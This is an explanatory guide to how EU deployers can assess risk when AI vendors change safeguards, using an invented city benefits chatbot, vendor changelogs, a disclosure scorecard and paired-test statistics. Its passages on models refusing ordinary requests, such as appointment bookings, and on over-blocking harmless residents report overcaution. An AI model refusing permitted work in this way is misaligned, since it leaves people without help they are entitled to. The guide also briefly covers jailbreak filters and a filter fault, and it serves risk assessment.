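# How organisations should assess risk when vendors change AI safeguards

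## Who controls an AI system's safeguards

Safeguards are the features of an AI system meant to prevent or limit harm, such as filters that block violent text, refusals that a company trains into its model, and limits on the data a chatbot can reach. Most organisations that use AI pay a vendor for access to a model, and the safeguards come with it. The organisation can adjust some of these safeguards, but the vendor can change most of them, including after the organisation has assessed the product's risks and opened it to the public. The EU has no rule specifically about such changes, so organisations have to work out their duties from general rules on AI and data protection.

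Suppose a city in the EU runs a chatbot that advises residents on benefits. The city wrote the chatbot's instructions and connected it to the benefits handbook, but the model runs on the vendor's servers, and the vendor's filter checks each question and answer. The city has never changed the filter's settings, so the vendor's defaults apply. The vendor then announces that the default filter will block less in the next version of the model.

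The vendor made this decision, and the city, as the deployer (the organisation that uses the system in its work), has to accept it. The decision mostly affects residents. A woman who describes her partner's threats while asking about emergency housing may now get an answer instead of the error the old filter would have given her. A teenager may read something abusive that the old filter would have stopped. The change can also affect people who never use the chatbot, such as the children and partners whom residents write about.

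The example is invented, but it has real precedents. New York built a chatbot on Microsoft's cloud platform as part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's digital services. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the foundations alone reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and the new mayor planned to shut the chatbot down after journalists had caught it telling businesses to break the law. The precedent for the filter comes from Google, which in July 2024 blocked content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe unless a developer chose otherwise. That September, *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024) announced that the filters would not apply by default on two new versions of Google's Gemini models, so that developers could choose the configuration that suited them best.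 Developers who had already chosen one would be little affected, but those who had relied on the old default would lose the filter when they moved to the new models.

### The layers of safeguard

Besides filters, an AI system's safeguards include the behaviour that the vendor trains into the model, such as refusals. Some vendors let customers fine-tune a hosted model, meaning train it further on their own examples, which can weaken its refusals. Microsoft evaluates fine-tuned models for harmful responses and rates each one as deployable or not. Deployers can also steer some of a model's behaviour through instructions, without fine-tuning it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company's public document on how its models should behave separates hard rules from defaults. Developers and users can override the defaults, for instance on tone or point of view,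 but not the hard rules, which mostly forbid help with serious harm.

Because OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, anyone can see when the company changes its intentions, but it is harder to see when the model changes. OpenAI usually writes the document to run up to three months ahead of what its models do, and it acknowledges that training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. A city therefore has to test its own chatbot to find out how it behaves today, even after reading the latest version of the document.

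Input and output filters are separate programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out. Google's *Safety and content filters* explains that they act as a barrier and do not steer the model. This distinction helps when working out why a chatbot refused a request. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, Mujtaba (2026) complained to Microsoft that a model kept refusing to help with medical appointment bookings and a job portal, although the filters for violence and self-harm were at their lowest blocking level. One customer's post does not establish the cause. But when a filter blocks something on that service, Microsoft returns an error or a code that names the filter. A polite refusal in words therefore probably came from the model, in which case changing the filter settings would not have fixed it.

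Google's *Safety settings*, the current guide for developers who use Gemini through its API (the interface that lets other programs send it requests), illustrates what a deployer can adjust. It lists five adjustable categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past the filters. The developer picks one of four levels for each category.

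| Level in Google's settings menu | Value in the API | What the filter blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Off | off | Nothing |
| Block few | block_only_high | Content with a high probability of being unsafe |
| Block some | block_medium_and_above | Content with a medium or high probability |
| Block most | block_low_and_above | Content with a low, medium or high probability |

For Gemini 2.5 and later models, the adjustable safety filters are off by default in every category. Google cites the models' "inherent safety" as the reason and advises developers to adjust the settings only if their application consistently needs it. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* says some protections stay on whatever the developer chooses, such as those against child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons.

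The levels in the table measure how likely content is to be unsafe, not how bad it would be. In Google's example, the filter might rate "The robot punched me" as more probably unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though a reader might well find the second sentence more severe. For customers who use Gemini through Google's cloud service, Google says the API weighs both probability and severity by default, while the cloud console, the web page where staff can choose the same settings, uses probability alone. "Block some" can therefore block different things depending on how the city bought the model and who set the level.

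Microsoft's Azure cloud, by contrast, filters hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm by default, at medium severity and above, in both prompts and answers. Any customer can change these thresholds, but switching a filter off requires Microsoft's approval, which only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can get. A city that never changed the default settings would therefore have these filters with Microsoft but lack the other vendor's adjustable filters. Microsoft's filters may not protect all residents equally. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for these four categories in eight languages, including English, German, French and Spanish, and warns that quality may vary in others. A city with many Polish or Arabic speakers would have to run its own tests.

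Vendors can also change a filter without changing the customer's setting. Google does not update the adjustable filter of a released model version, but it may ship a different filter with the next version. After an upgrade, the city's settings page could still show "Block some" even though the filter had changed. If the city sets the filter to Off, Google's cloud service returns no safety scores, so the city would have no record of what the filter might have caught.

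The deployer has the most direct control over the system prompt, the instructions that its software sends to the model with each conversation. The city might use it to keep the chatbot to benefits questions, or to make it refer anyone in danger to an emergency line. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls the businesses that write these prompts operators. It compares an operator to a business owner who takes on staff from an agency whose code of conduct takes precedence over the owner's instructions. Operators can loosen or restrict Claude's default behaviour within Anthropic's policies. They can also let users adjust it, but only as far as the operators themselves may.

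The city knows when it edits its own prompt, but residents usually do not. Anthropic trains Claude to assume that users may be unable to see the operator's instructions. The vendor can change a prompt's effect without editing it, because a new model may follow the same instructions more or less closely. The 2024 Gemini release that removed the default filters also changed how well the models followed users' instructions, as Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick noted.

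Limits on tools and data matter more once a chatbot can act as well as talk. If the city let its chatbot look up case files or submit forms, it would be running what vendors call an agent. The city would decide which databases and tools to connect, and the vendor would supply checks on what passes between these and the chatbot. Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, Foundry, offers checks at four points: what the user types, what the agent sends to a tool, what the tool sends back, and the final answer. The two tool checks are still in preview and exist only for agents.

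These settings are easy to get wrong. If staff assign an agent its own set of checks, that set replaces all the checks on the underlying model. Microsoft gives an example in which an agent checks for violence in what the user types and reads, but nothing passing between the agent and its tools is scanned. Managing these checks requires an account owner's permissions. In a city administration, the account owner is probably in the IT department, and the data protection officer may have no way to see that a setting has changed.

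Whoever runs a product decides whether to check users' age or identity. Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai, its chat service, to be over 18, but expects that minors will sometimes use Claude anyway, including through other companies' products. The benefits chatbot is the city's product, so the city decides whether to ask for an age or a login, while the vendor decides how the model responds to someone who seems to be a child. OpenAI adds safeguards for users under 18, but notes that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the conversation and rarely has information about protections outside the conversation. Residents would notice a new login page at once, but if the vendor changed how its model responds to suspected minors, the city would find out from an announcement or from reading the chatbot's answers.

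Vendors also check their customers' identity. Microsoft restricts some models to customers that meet its eligibility criteria, so it can decide whether the city gets a particular model.

The last safeguard is logging and monitoring, which the vendor and the city each do separately. Microsoft runs automated checks for signs that customers or their users are breaking its terms. If something looks suspicious, it may select a sample of prompts and answers for review, usually by another AI model and sometimes by authorised employees. Some customers can get approval to turn off the storage and human review, although automated review may continue. They can confirm that these are off by checking that the "ContentLogging" property appears in their account with the value "false".

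This monitoring is meant to detect misuse of the service, so it may not pick up errors such as wrong advice about housing benefit. To find out whether a filter change has led to worse advice or more blocked questions, the city needs records of its own conversations. Keeping those records creates privacy risks, and the city decides who may read them. Residents will not know about the vendor's monitoring or the city's unless somebody tells them.

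### Legal roles and the two assessments

EU law divides responsibility along other lines. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows the EU's AI Act as amended in July 2026. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. It makes no difference whether anyone pays for it. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. (Anthropic's "operator" is usually a deployer in this sense. The Act has its own, much wider meaning for "operator", which covers providers, deployers, importers and others.)

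If the city buys a finished benefits chatbot sold under the vendor's name, the vendor is the provider and the city is the deployer. For many public chatbots, however, the city hires a contractor to build one on a hosted model and launches it under the city's own name. Under the Act's wording, the city is then probably both the provider and the deployer of the chatbot, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. The vendor remains the provider of the underlying general-purpose model.

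A deployer can also take on a provider's duties later. Under Article 25, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, this happens if the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A high-risk system is one in a category that carries the Act's strictest duties short of a ban.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The city decided to collect residents' questions to advise them on benefits, so it is the controller for that use. The vendor that runs those questions through its model is normally a processor. If the vendor used the questions for its own purposes, such as training new models, it would become a controller for those purposes. Microsoft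 promises not to train foundation models on customers' prompts without their permission.

One organisation can therefore hold several roles at once. In the contractor example, the city is a provider, a deployer and a controller. The vendor is a provider under the AI Act and a processor under the GDPR. If it uses its own chatbot to answer its employees' questions, it is also a deployer and a controller. These roles do not depend on who can change the filter, so a city can have a controller's full responsibility for a chatbot even if it cannot set the chatbot's main safeguards.

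A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a process for finding and reducing the risks that a use of personal data creates. The GDPR requires one where the risk to people is likely to be high. *Data Protection Impact Assessments*, a guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, says a DPIA must at least describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures against them. The controller remains accountable even if someone else carries out the DPIA, and the processor should help and supply information.

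The AI Act's counterpart is the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which public bodies, private providers of public services and some credit and insurance firms must carry out before they first use certain high-risk systems. According to the text in Osborne Clarke, it covers how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups the system may harm and in what way, how humans will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs. When assessing possible harm, the deployer must consider the information the provider gives it about the system.

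## What counts as a safeguard change and how deployers learn of it

Both assessments describe the chatbot as it worked when the city wrote them, so the city needs to notice when they are no longer accurate. A safeguard change is any change by the vendor that alters what a safeguard does in the deployer's use. This definition applies whatever the vendor calls the change and whether or not the city changed any settings. One release can be a safeguard change for some customers and not for others. For example, an improvement in how a vendor's filter handles programming code may make a large difference to a company whose chatbot writes software but none to residents asking about benefits.

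The definition covers changes that tighten safeguards as well as those that loosen them, because a stricter filter can stop a resident from getting help they need. It excludes changes to price or speed and changes to features the city does not use.

### Seven kinds of change

| Kind of change | What the vendor does | Possible effect on the benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Changed default | Picks a different setting for customers who chose none | The filter stops blocking abuse, because the city never set a level |
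| Moved threshold | Keeps the name of a level but changes the point at which it blocks | "Block some" lets through answers that it used to stop |
| Retrained filter | Changes how the filter scores text | A description of domestic violence gets a higher or lower score than before |
| Replaced model | Runs a new model, sometimes under the old name | The chatbot refuses fewer questions, or follows the city's instructions less closely |
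| Revised usage policy | Changes what customers and their users may do | The vendor starts flagging conversations on a newly restricted subject |
| New control, off until enabled | Adds a safeguard that does nothing by itself | Residents get no extra protection until staff switch it on |
| Withdrawn control | Removes a filter or a setting | The city loses a protection that its assessment lists |

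A new control that is switched off when released does not yet count as a safeguard change, because residents see no difference. The city should still record it, since staff may now be able to reduce a risk they previously had to accept. A revised usage policy also does not count until the vendor enforces it through monitoring or filters, or trains a model to follow it.

The city can sometimes tell whether a threshold was moved or a filter was retrained, but residents can't, because in both cases they see only that the chatbot blocks more or less than it did. Google's cloud service, for example, returns a score between 0 and 1 and a level for each kind of harm. In its sample outputs, a probability score of 0.95 counts as high and one of 0.72 as medium. If a passage still scored 0.72 after an upgrade but now counted as high, Google would have moved the threshold. If the same passage now scored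 0.3, Google would have changed the filter itself.

Google has also changed what its levels measure. For models older than Gemini 1.5, the cloud service by default blocks answers based only on how likely they are to be harmful, while for later models it also considers how severe the harm would be. A customer who upgraded and kept the level "medium and above" therefore got a different rule, under which an answer unlikely to be harmful could now be blocked if the harm would be severe.

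### The same setting, a different result

The difficult case for any definition is one where the filter behaves differently although the customer's chosen setting hasn't changed. A developer posting as ChrisMICDUP on Google's cloud forum described such a case in a thread about safety settings that seemed to have stopped working after a model upgrade. The developer had set every filter to block only content with a high probability of being unsafe. With the old version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a test message containing obscenities and a threat to kill received high ratings for harassment and dangerous content, which triggered the filter. With the new version, the same code and message produced a negligible rating for dangerous content and low ratings for everything else, so the message wasn't blocked.

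This was the September 2024 release that removed the default filters. The developer had explicitly chosen a filter level, which should have protected against that change. Someone replying on the forum thought Google had probably changed the filter, since Google does not version its filters separately from the model. Google's documentation supports the general point but does not prove the cause in this case, because the ratings describe the model's response, and the new model may have answered the same message more mildly.

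The developer then switched to the strictest level, but still saw remarks get through that seemed unsafe. The results were also inconsistent. The filter at least once allowed a remark about keeping old white men out of public swimming pools, and another time blocked it with a high rating for harassment.

Defining a safeguard change by its effect covers cases where one version blocks a threat to kill and the next lets it through, even if the settings stay the same. A definition based on settings would be easy to apply, since the city could compare two screenshots of its settings page, but it would miss these cases. However, almost any new model alters some answers, and the same model can treat the same message differently on two occasions. Testing a single message before and after an upgrade therefore provides only weak evidence, and the city has to repeat its tests to distinguish a safeguard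 change from ordinary variation.

### What Google, Amazon and Microsoft changed

The September 2024 release loosened two layers. It dropped the default filters, and Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick announced that the new models would also refuse less often across many topics. Customers could receive the release without asking for it because of how developers call a model by name. The name can be a snapshot, which identifies one fixed version, or an alias, which the vendor can point to a new version. Willison (2024), in *Updated production-ready Gemini models*, noted that aliases ending in "latest" would move to the new models within days, while names ending in "001" would still refer to the old ones. Apidog's *Google Gemini API*, a copy of Google's changelog, dates the switch to the day of the announcement. If the city's software had used the alias and the default filter, the city would have lost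 that filter with little or no warning and without changing its code.

Google kept changing the defaults afterwards. By November 2025, the default was "Block none" for newer stable models and still "Block some" for the rest. For civic integrity, a category covering election-related content, the default was "Block none" for two Gemini 2.0 models and "Block most" for all others, though "Block most" applied only in AI Studio, Google's web tool for developers. In October 2026, the same guide no longer listed civic integrity. It listed the jailbreak filter instead, which, like the other filters, is off until someone enables it.

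Documentation does not always make the default clear. Google's guide for cloud customers says that filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. Further down, the list of filter levels accompanying a Gemini 2.5 Flash example marks "medium and above" as the default. An employee who read only the example could reasonably conclude that the chatbot had a filter.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to many companies' models through a service called Bedrock, and offers a separate set of filters called Guardrails. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) introduced a Standard tier, which supports up to 60 languages and handles typing errors better. The existing filters, which support English, French and Spanish, became the Classic tier. Customers must change their configuration to move from Classic to Standard, so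 a city with many Polish or Arabic speakers would get the wider language support only if somebody knew to switch.

According to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, the choice of tier lets customers decide when to adopt new capabilities and when to keep their filters consistent. AWS suggests that a customer might stay on Classic if it has tuned its thresholds for that tier and not yet re-tested them on Standard. This advice concerns the grounding check, which compares an answer with its source documents. Classic applies the check strictly and can block valid answers that summarise the source or reason from it, while Standard accepts such answers. Standard would probably give the benefits chatbot's users more useful replies, but perhaps also let through more misreadings of the handbook. Standard also relies on cross-region inference, so AWS may process text in a different region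 from the one the customer uses. The city's data protection officer would want to know this before anyone switched.

AWS can change a tier's filters after a customer has chosen that tier. In November 2025 it upgraded the Standard tier's filters to handle computer code better, "without requiring changes to existing configurations", according to its *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. A customer who had chosen Standard in June therefore had a different filter by the end of the year, with the same settings. The city could reasonably conclude after a short test that this was not a safeguard change in its own use, because residents rarely paste code into a benefits chatbot, but a company that runs a coding assistant could not reasonably conclude the same.

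The same log records a change to an access limit under the label "New feature". In October 2025, AWS enabled access to all of Bedrock's models by default for anyone with the right account permissions. If the city had relied on the old default to keep its staff to one approved model, it would now have to enforce that limit through its own permissions. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (AWS, 2026) describes a later feature that lets central administrators impose the same filters on every account in an organisation, but they have to set this up themselves.

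Microsoft's recent changes to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software, concern employees more than residents, although employees' files and emails are often about residents. Several of the changes determine which companies' models may process that material. On 7 January 2026, Microsoft switched on Anthropic's models for most business customers. Anthropic acts as a subprocessor, meaning that it handles data on Microsoft's behalf. The models were off by default for customers in the EU, the UK and the EFTA countries, such as Norway and Switzerland. Microsoft also removed the older setting that had let customers opt in to Anthropic's own terms.

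A few months later, Microsoft turned Anthropic's models on by default in Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint for European customers whose accounts dated from after 25 March 2026. It told older customers to look up their default in the Message Center, where it posts notices to administrators. The models process data for these three programs outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data in the region. itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, a copy of one such notice, gives 4 May 2026 as the start date for Excel and PowerPoint for customers who keep the default. An official who noted in January that the models were "off in the EU" could therefore have been wrong by summer. For models that OpenAI runs itself, Microsoft promised in *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* a setting that would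 initially be off on 9 July 2026.

Some of Copilot's new controls take effect only after an administrator acts, while others apply automatically. Microsoft's data loss prevention policies can stop Copilot from using certain sensitive information. Microsoft delivered a default policy of this kind to customers worldwide in January 2026, but in simulation mode, so it blocks nothing until an administrator enables it. In another update, Microsoft automatically extended customers' existing Copilot policies to cover emails. A third control lets administrators allow chosen employees to turn off Copilot Chat's protection against harmful content, which Microsoft intends for work such as investigations and legal review. This control has no effect until someone assigns it, according to Topedia's *Admins can configure harmful content protection in Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

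A control can also fail while it appears to be on. In early 2026 Copilot Chat used emails marked confidential even where an organisation's policy prohibited this. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's advisory, which attributed the fault to a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, Microsoft issued the advisory on 3 February, and a fix was reaching customers by 10 February. The fault had affected the author's organisation, but the author, who writes about this software for a living, learned of it from a reader's comment after the fix had arrived.

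Microsoft told Fox News that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see, and that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact". Even if both statements are true, the safeguard did not do what customers had set it to do. Office 365 IT Pros asked whether the fault had always existed or was introduced by a change. If an update introduced it, Microsoft changed the safeguard unintentionally. If the policy had never worked for those two folders, the fix was itself a safeguard change, and any assessment that relied on the policy had been wrong from the start.

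### What vendors disclose

To follow all of this, a deployer would have had to read a developer blog, a documentation log, an administrators' message centre and a list of service faults. These mostly reach IT staff, and the person who maintains the DPIA may have no login for some of them. AWS offers a feed for its documentation log, but the entry on the upgraded filters sits between one on importing custom models and one on pricing and priority tiers. Independent sites republish some of Microsoft's notices, which helps people outside IT find them.

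Some changes never reach any of these channels. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026) warns that when a cloud company updates a model, behaviour can silently change across every prompt in an application. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) measured how well outsiders can detect this from what companies publish. It calls an update silent if the company does not publicly link it to a named version and a date. Amazon's November upgrade is a borderline case. AWS gave a date, but "Standard tier" names a product level that AWS can upgrade again, so it does not identify a fixed version of the filter.

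Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Their scorecard has 29 questions about version names, changelogs, differences between chatbots and APIs, retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. The nine averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Cohere had 22, but two questions did not apply to it because it has no comparable chatbot, so its percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's.

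| What Abraham and Bucknall looked for | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 |
| Published safety measurements | 7 |
| Documented names that customers can fix to one version | 5 |
| Terms that permit benchmarking | 3 |
| A published map from aliases to snapshots | 2 |
| Safety-relevant changes flagged in release notes | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot | 1, in part |
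| A way for outsiders to match the model they receive to its evaluation | 0 |
| A content policy tied to a model version | 0 |

Most of these companies publish a good deal about safety but don't link their tests to the product they sell. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5, for instance, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers of its API can choose a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Nothing in the document connects the two, so the city could read the results without learning whether they apply to the model it pays for. Anthropic came closest, because it states that it ran the evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions, including some with the safeguards removed. No company lets an outsider confirm that the model, system prompt and filters behind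 an API match the ones it evaluated.

Aliases widen the gap. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while the model behind it went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. The format of a name doesn't reliably show whether the model behind it can change. Since its Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic has used undated names for fixed snapshots, so customers have to check the documentation to learn which names can be pointed to a different model. The hosting company Groq automatically sends requests for some older models to newer ones.

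Using a snapshot protects the city from only some changes. It keeps the same model and, with Gemini, the same adjustable filter, since Google does not update that filter for a released version. It would not have stopped Amazon's upgrade, because Guardrails is a separate product from the models it checks. It also does not protect against a revised usage policy, because all nine companies apply their policies to the whole service. Vendors eventually retire snapshots, so the city can only postpone a replacement.

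Eight of the nine companies publish release notes, but only two flag changes that bear on safety, and only two offer a feed that software can read. Outside testing could fill part of this gap, but six companies have terms that restrict it or might do so. Cohere prohibits benchmarking, despite its high score for transparency. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services for competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall think these terms could plausibly extend to benchmarking. A city that tests its own chatbot is hardly a competitor, but it should make sure that its contract permits the tests.

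Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven hosts, companies that run other developers' models: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate. Six met three of four criteria, and Fireworks AI met two. Two hosts show that better disclosure is possible. Replicate identifies each version by a code computed from its contents, so a customer who has noted the code can later check that the model hasn't changed. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model, which can affect the answers.

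One rater assigned the scores, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported them but did not score the companies independently, so a few points' difference between two companies means little. The zeros are more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples. But they used only public documents and ordinary API access, and Meta's API was partly closed to them. A zero therefore means that outsiders could find nothing, and the company may still keep good records or inform large customers privately. The scorecard measures disclosure and cannot show how often vendors change safeguards silently. Abraham and Bucknall propose triggers for disclosure and re-evaluation, but they describe the thresholds as illustrative.

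### One model behind different safeguards

A model's safeguards depend largely on how people access it. In a chat app, the vendor writes the system prompt, chooses the filters and decides what the chatbot may look up. A developer who uses the vendor's API gets the model and its trained refusals, and has to supply most of the rest. A cloud host may add its own filters. Abraham and Bucknall found that Azure filters OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not apply the same filtering. If the city's contractor moved the chatbot from Azure to OpenAI's API, residents could lose a filter even though the model's name stayed the same.

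Safeguards also differ between products from the same company. Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft's Azure service both use OpenAI's models but have separate sets of guardrails, according to the blogger kurtsh (2025) in *Protecting customers with AI Guardrails in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Google's guide to the Gemini API lists an adjustable jailbreak filter and four other categories, whereas its guide for cloud customers lists only those four. A notice about one product may therefore not apply to another, so the city has to record which service its chatbot uses as well as which model.

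Retirement dates also differ between routes. Anthropic retired its Claude 3 Haiku model from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's listing kept it available until 10 September, so two customers of the same model could be forced to replace it 143 days apart. Changes to chat apps are the hardest to track. Seven of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied run both a chatbot and an API, and none of them discloses which snapshot the chatbot is using. Only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its changelog for developers. An official who tries a few questions in the vendor's public app therefore learns little about what residents will get from the city's own chatbot.

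## What risk a safeguard change creates and how to measure it

Once the city knows that the vendor is changing the filter, it has to work out who could be hurt, how badly and how often. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the GDPR similarly refers to the likelihood and severity of risks to people's rights and freedoms. Both laws concern harm to people. The city also faces risks of its own, such as fines, lawsuits and bad press, but these are separate, and a change can lower them while raising the risk to people, or the reverse.

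The harm a safeguard change causes to people can differ from the harm it causes to the city. If the new filter let through an answer that helped a man find his former partner's address, the harm could be grave even if nobody ever traced it to the chatbot and the city never paid anything. A screenshot of the chatbot insulting the mayor might embarrass the city for a week but hurt almost nobody.

*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) sets out a framework for weighing what an AI system delivers against what it costs. It warns that if an operator counts only its own refunds, fines and legal exposure, it leaves out harm to people who can claim little or nothing, and the system looks more efficient than it is. The paper recommends counting the damage to everyone affected. For severe harms, such as disclosing sensitive personal data, it recommends setting a maximum probability that applies regardless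 of savings elsewhere.

### Looser filters, stricter filters and new monitoring

A looser filter can let through abuse or help someone hurt another person, while a stricter one can turn away people with ordinary questions (over-blocking). The harm from over-blocking depends on what else the person can do. A resident with a caseworker's phone number loses a few minutes, but a woman asking about emergency housing at night, on a phone she shares with her partner, may not try again. Abbas and colleagues note that a refusal places little burden on the operator but leaves the user with the unfinished work.

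The city can't estimate how often a chatbot goes along with harmful prompts from how often it refuses harmless ones, or vice versa. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models that anyone can download on four sets of harmful and harmless prompts. The two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), so a stricter chatbot is not necessarily safer. On one of these sets, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of harmful ones. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 29.7%. Airavata, a model for Indian languages, did badly on both, with 40.7% and 11.7%.

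New monitoring can cause harm even if every answer stays the same. Suppose the vendor starts flagging 1% of the city's 50,000 monthly conversations for possible human review, or 500 conversations about debts, illness and family trouble. If only 100 of the 50,000 conversations are harmful, at least 400 of the flagged ones are harmless. Testing answers won't reveal this, so the city has to find out what the vendor stores, for how long, and who can read it.

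### Running the same prompts through both versions

For a filter change, the most direct method is a paired test, in which the city runs the same prompts through the old and new configurations and compares the outcomes prompt by prompt. The city first collects prompts, for instance from its own records with personal details removed, and invents others for dangers too rare to appear there. Before the test, staff label each prompt as harmful, meaning the filter should stop it, or harmless. They keep the system prompt, the handbook and all other settings the same, so that the configurations differ only by the vendor's change. They need to run the test while the old version is still available, or have saved its results.

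In this invented example, the city tests 400 harmful and 1,600 harmless prompts.

| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by both versions | 342 | 20 |
| Newly allowed (only the old version blocked them) | 30 | 60 |
| Newly blocked (only the new version blocks them) | 6 | 4 |
| Allowed by both versions | 22 | 1,516 |
| **Total** | **400** | **1,600** |

The old filter blocked 372 of the harmful prompts and the new one blocks 348. Wrongly blocked harmless prompts fall from 80 to 24. To check whether the loss of protection could be chance, the city can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the prompts whose outcome changed. If the update had no systematic effect, about half of the 36 changed harmful prompts should have moved in each direction. Instead 30 moved one way and 6 the other. The test statistic is the squared difference divided by the sum:

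(30 − 6)² / (30 + 6) = 576 / 36 = 16.0

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and one as high as 16.0 less than once in 10,000. Pairing makes the test more sensitive here. If the city had tried the old filter on 400 prompts and the new one on 400 different prompts, and got the same totals, the equivalent statistic would have been only 8.0.

A statistically significant result gives little information about the size of the effect. The new filter misses 13% of harmful prompts, up from 7%, but given the margin of error with 400 prompts, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 9 percentage points.

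The city can also compute how much behaviour changed overall. Abbas and colleagues propose a drift statistic for successive versions of a system:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request, and g_old(x) and g_new(x) are the outcomes the old and new versions give it, such as an answer, a block or a referral to a human. D is the probability that the outcomes differ. In the city's test, the outcome changed for 100 of 2,000 prompts, so D = 0.05.

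D is useful because it catches changes that cancel out in the totals. If the new filter had started allowing 30 harmful prompts and blocking 30 others, the block rate would not have moved, but D would have counted all 60 changes. However, D does not distinguish good changes from bad ones, so the 60 harmless questions that residents can now ask raise it just as the 30 newly allowed harmful prompts do. Abbas and colleagues therefore treat a nonzero value as a reason to inspect the changed requests. They also point out that D misses changes in what an answer says if the type of outcome stays the same, so it could be zero even if the chatbot started giving wrong advice on housing benefit.

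D also depends on the mix of prompts. A fifth of the city's test prompts are harmful, whereas nearly all prompts in real traffic are harmless. Outcomes changed for 9% of the harmful test prompts and 4% of the harmless ones, so D would be about 0.04 in real traffic.

### From the test to the residents

Suppose residents hold 50,000 conversations a month, of which 0.2% are harmful. Of those 100 conversations, the old filter would miss 7 and the new one 13. Of the 49,900 harmless ones, the old filter would wrongly block about 2,495 and the new one about 750. (A miss means only that the filter let something through. The model may still refuse by itself, so 13 is a ceiling on the harmful answers if the estimates hold.)

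The new filter cuts the share of conversations handled wrongly from about 5% to 1.5%, but this average treats all errors as equal. Counting each kind of error separately is more informative. The new filter turns away about 1,745 fewer residents each month but lets through 6 more harmful conversations. Deciding whether that is an improvement also requires judging how bad each error is. Most of the 1,745 residents might have rephrased their question, while a few might have missed a deadline for rent support. One of the 6 harmful conversations might involve a teenager who shrugs off an insult, and another might involve the man looking for his former partner. Multiplying probability by a severity score would produce a single number, but that number would depend on scores that somebody had to choose.

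The count also assumes that 0.2% of conversations are harmful, a figure the city may have guessed. If 1% were harmful, the safeguard change would raise misses from 35 to 65 a month.

Then there is the question of who bears the harm. Of the 400 harmful prompts, 100 were in a minority language.

| Harmful prompts | Blocked by old version | Blocked by new version | Missed before | Missed now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
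| Minority language (100) | 88 | 70 | 12% | 30% |
| Other languages (300) | 284 | 278 | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| All (400) | 372 | 348 | 7% | 13% |

Only a quarter of the harmful prompts were in the minority language, but it accounted for 18 of the 24 lost blocks. This is very unlikely to be chance. Even if all six newly blocked prompts were in that language, which would weaken the result most, McNemar's statistic for it would be 10.8. The evidence of a decline is weaker for the other languages. The overall miss rate of 13% therefore overstates the problem for most residents and badly understates it for people who write in the minority language.

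Abbas and colleagues argue that a limit on severe failures should hold for each affected group as well as on average. If a city accepted a miss rate of up to 15%, for example, the new filter would pass overall but fail for the minority language, where it misses nearly a third of what it should stop. Few residents may write in that language, so the monthly count of extra misses there could be tiny, but each of those residents would still face the higher miss rate.

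### Which languages and groups filters serve worse

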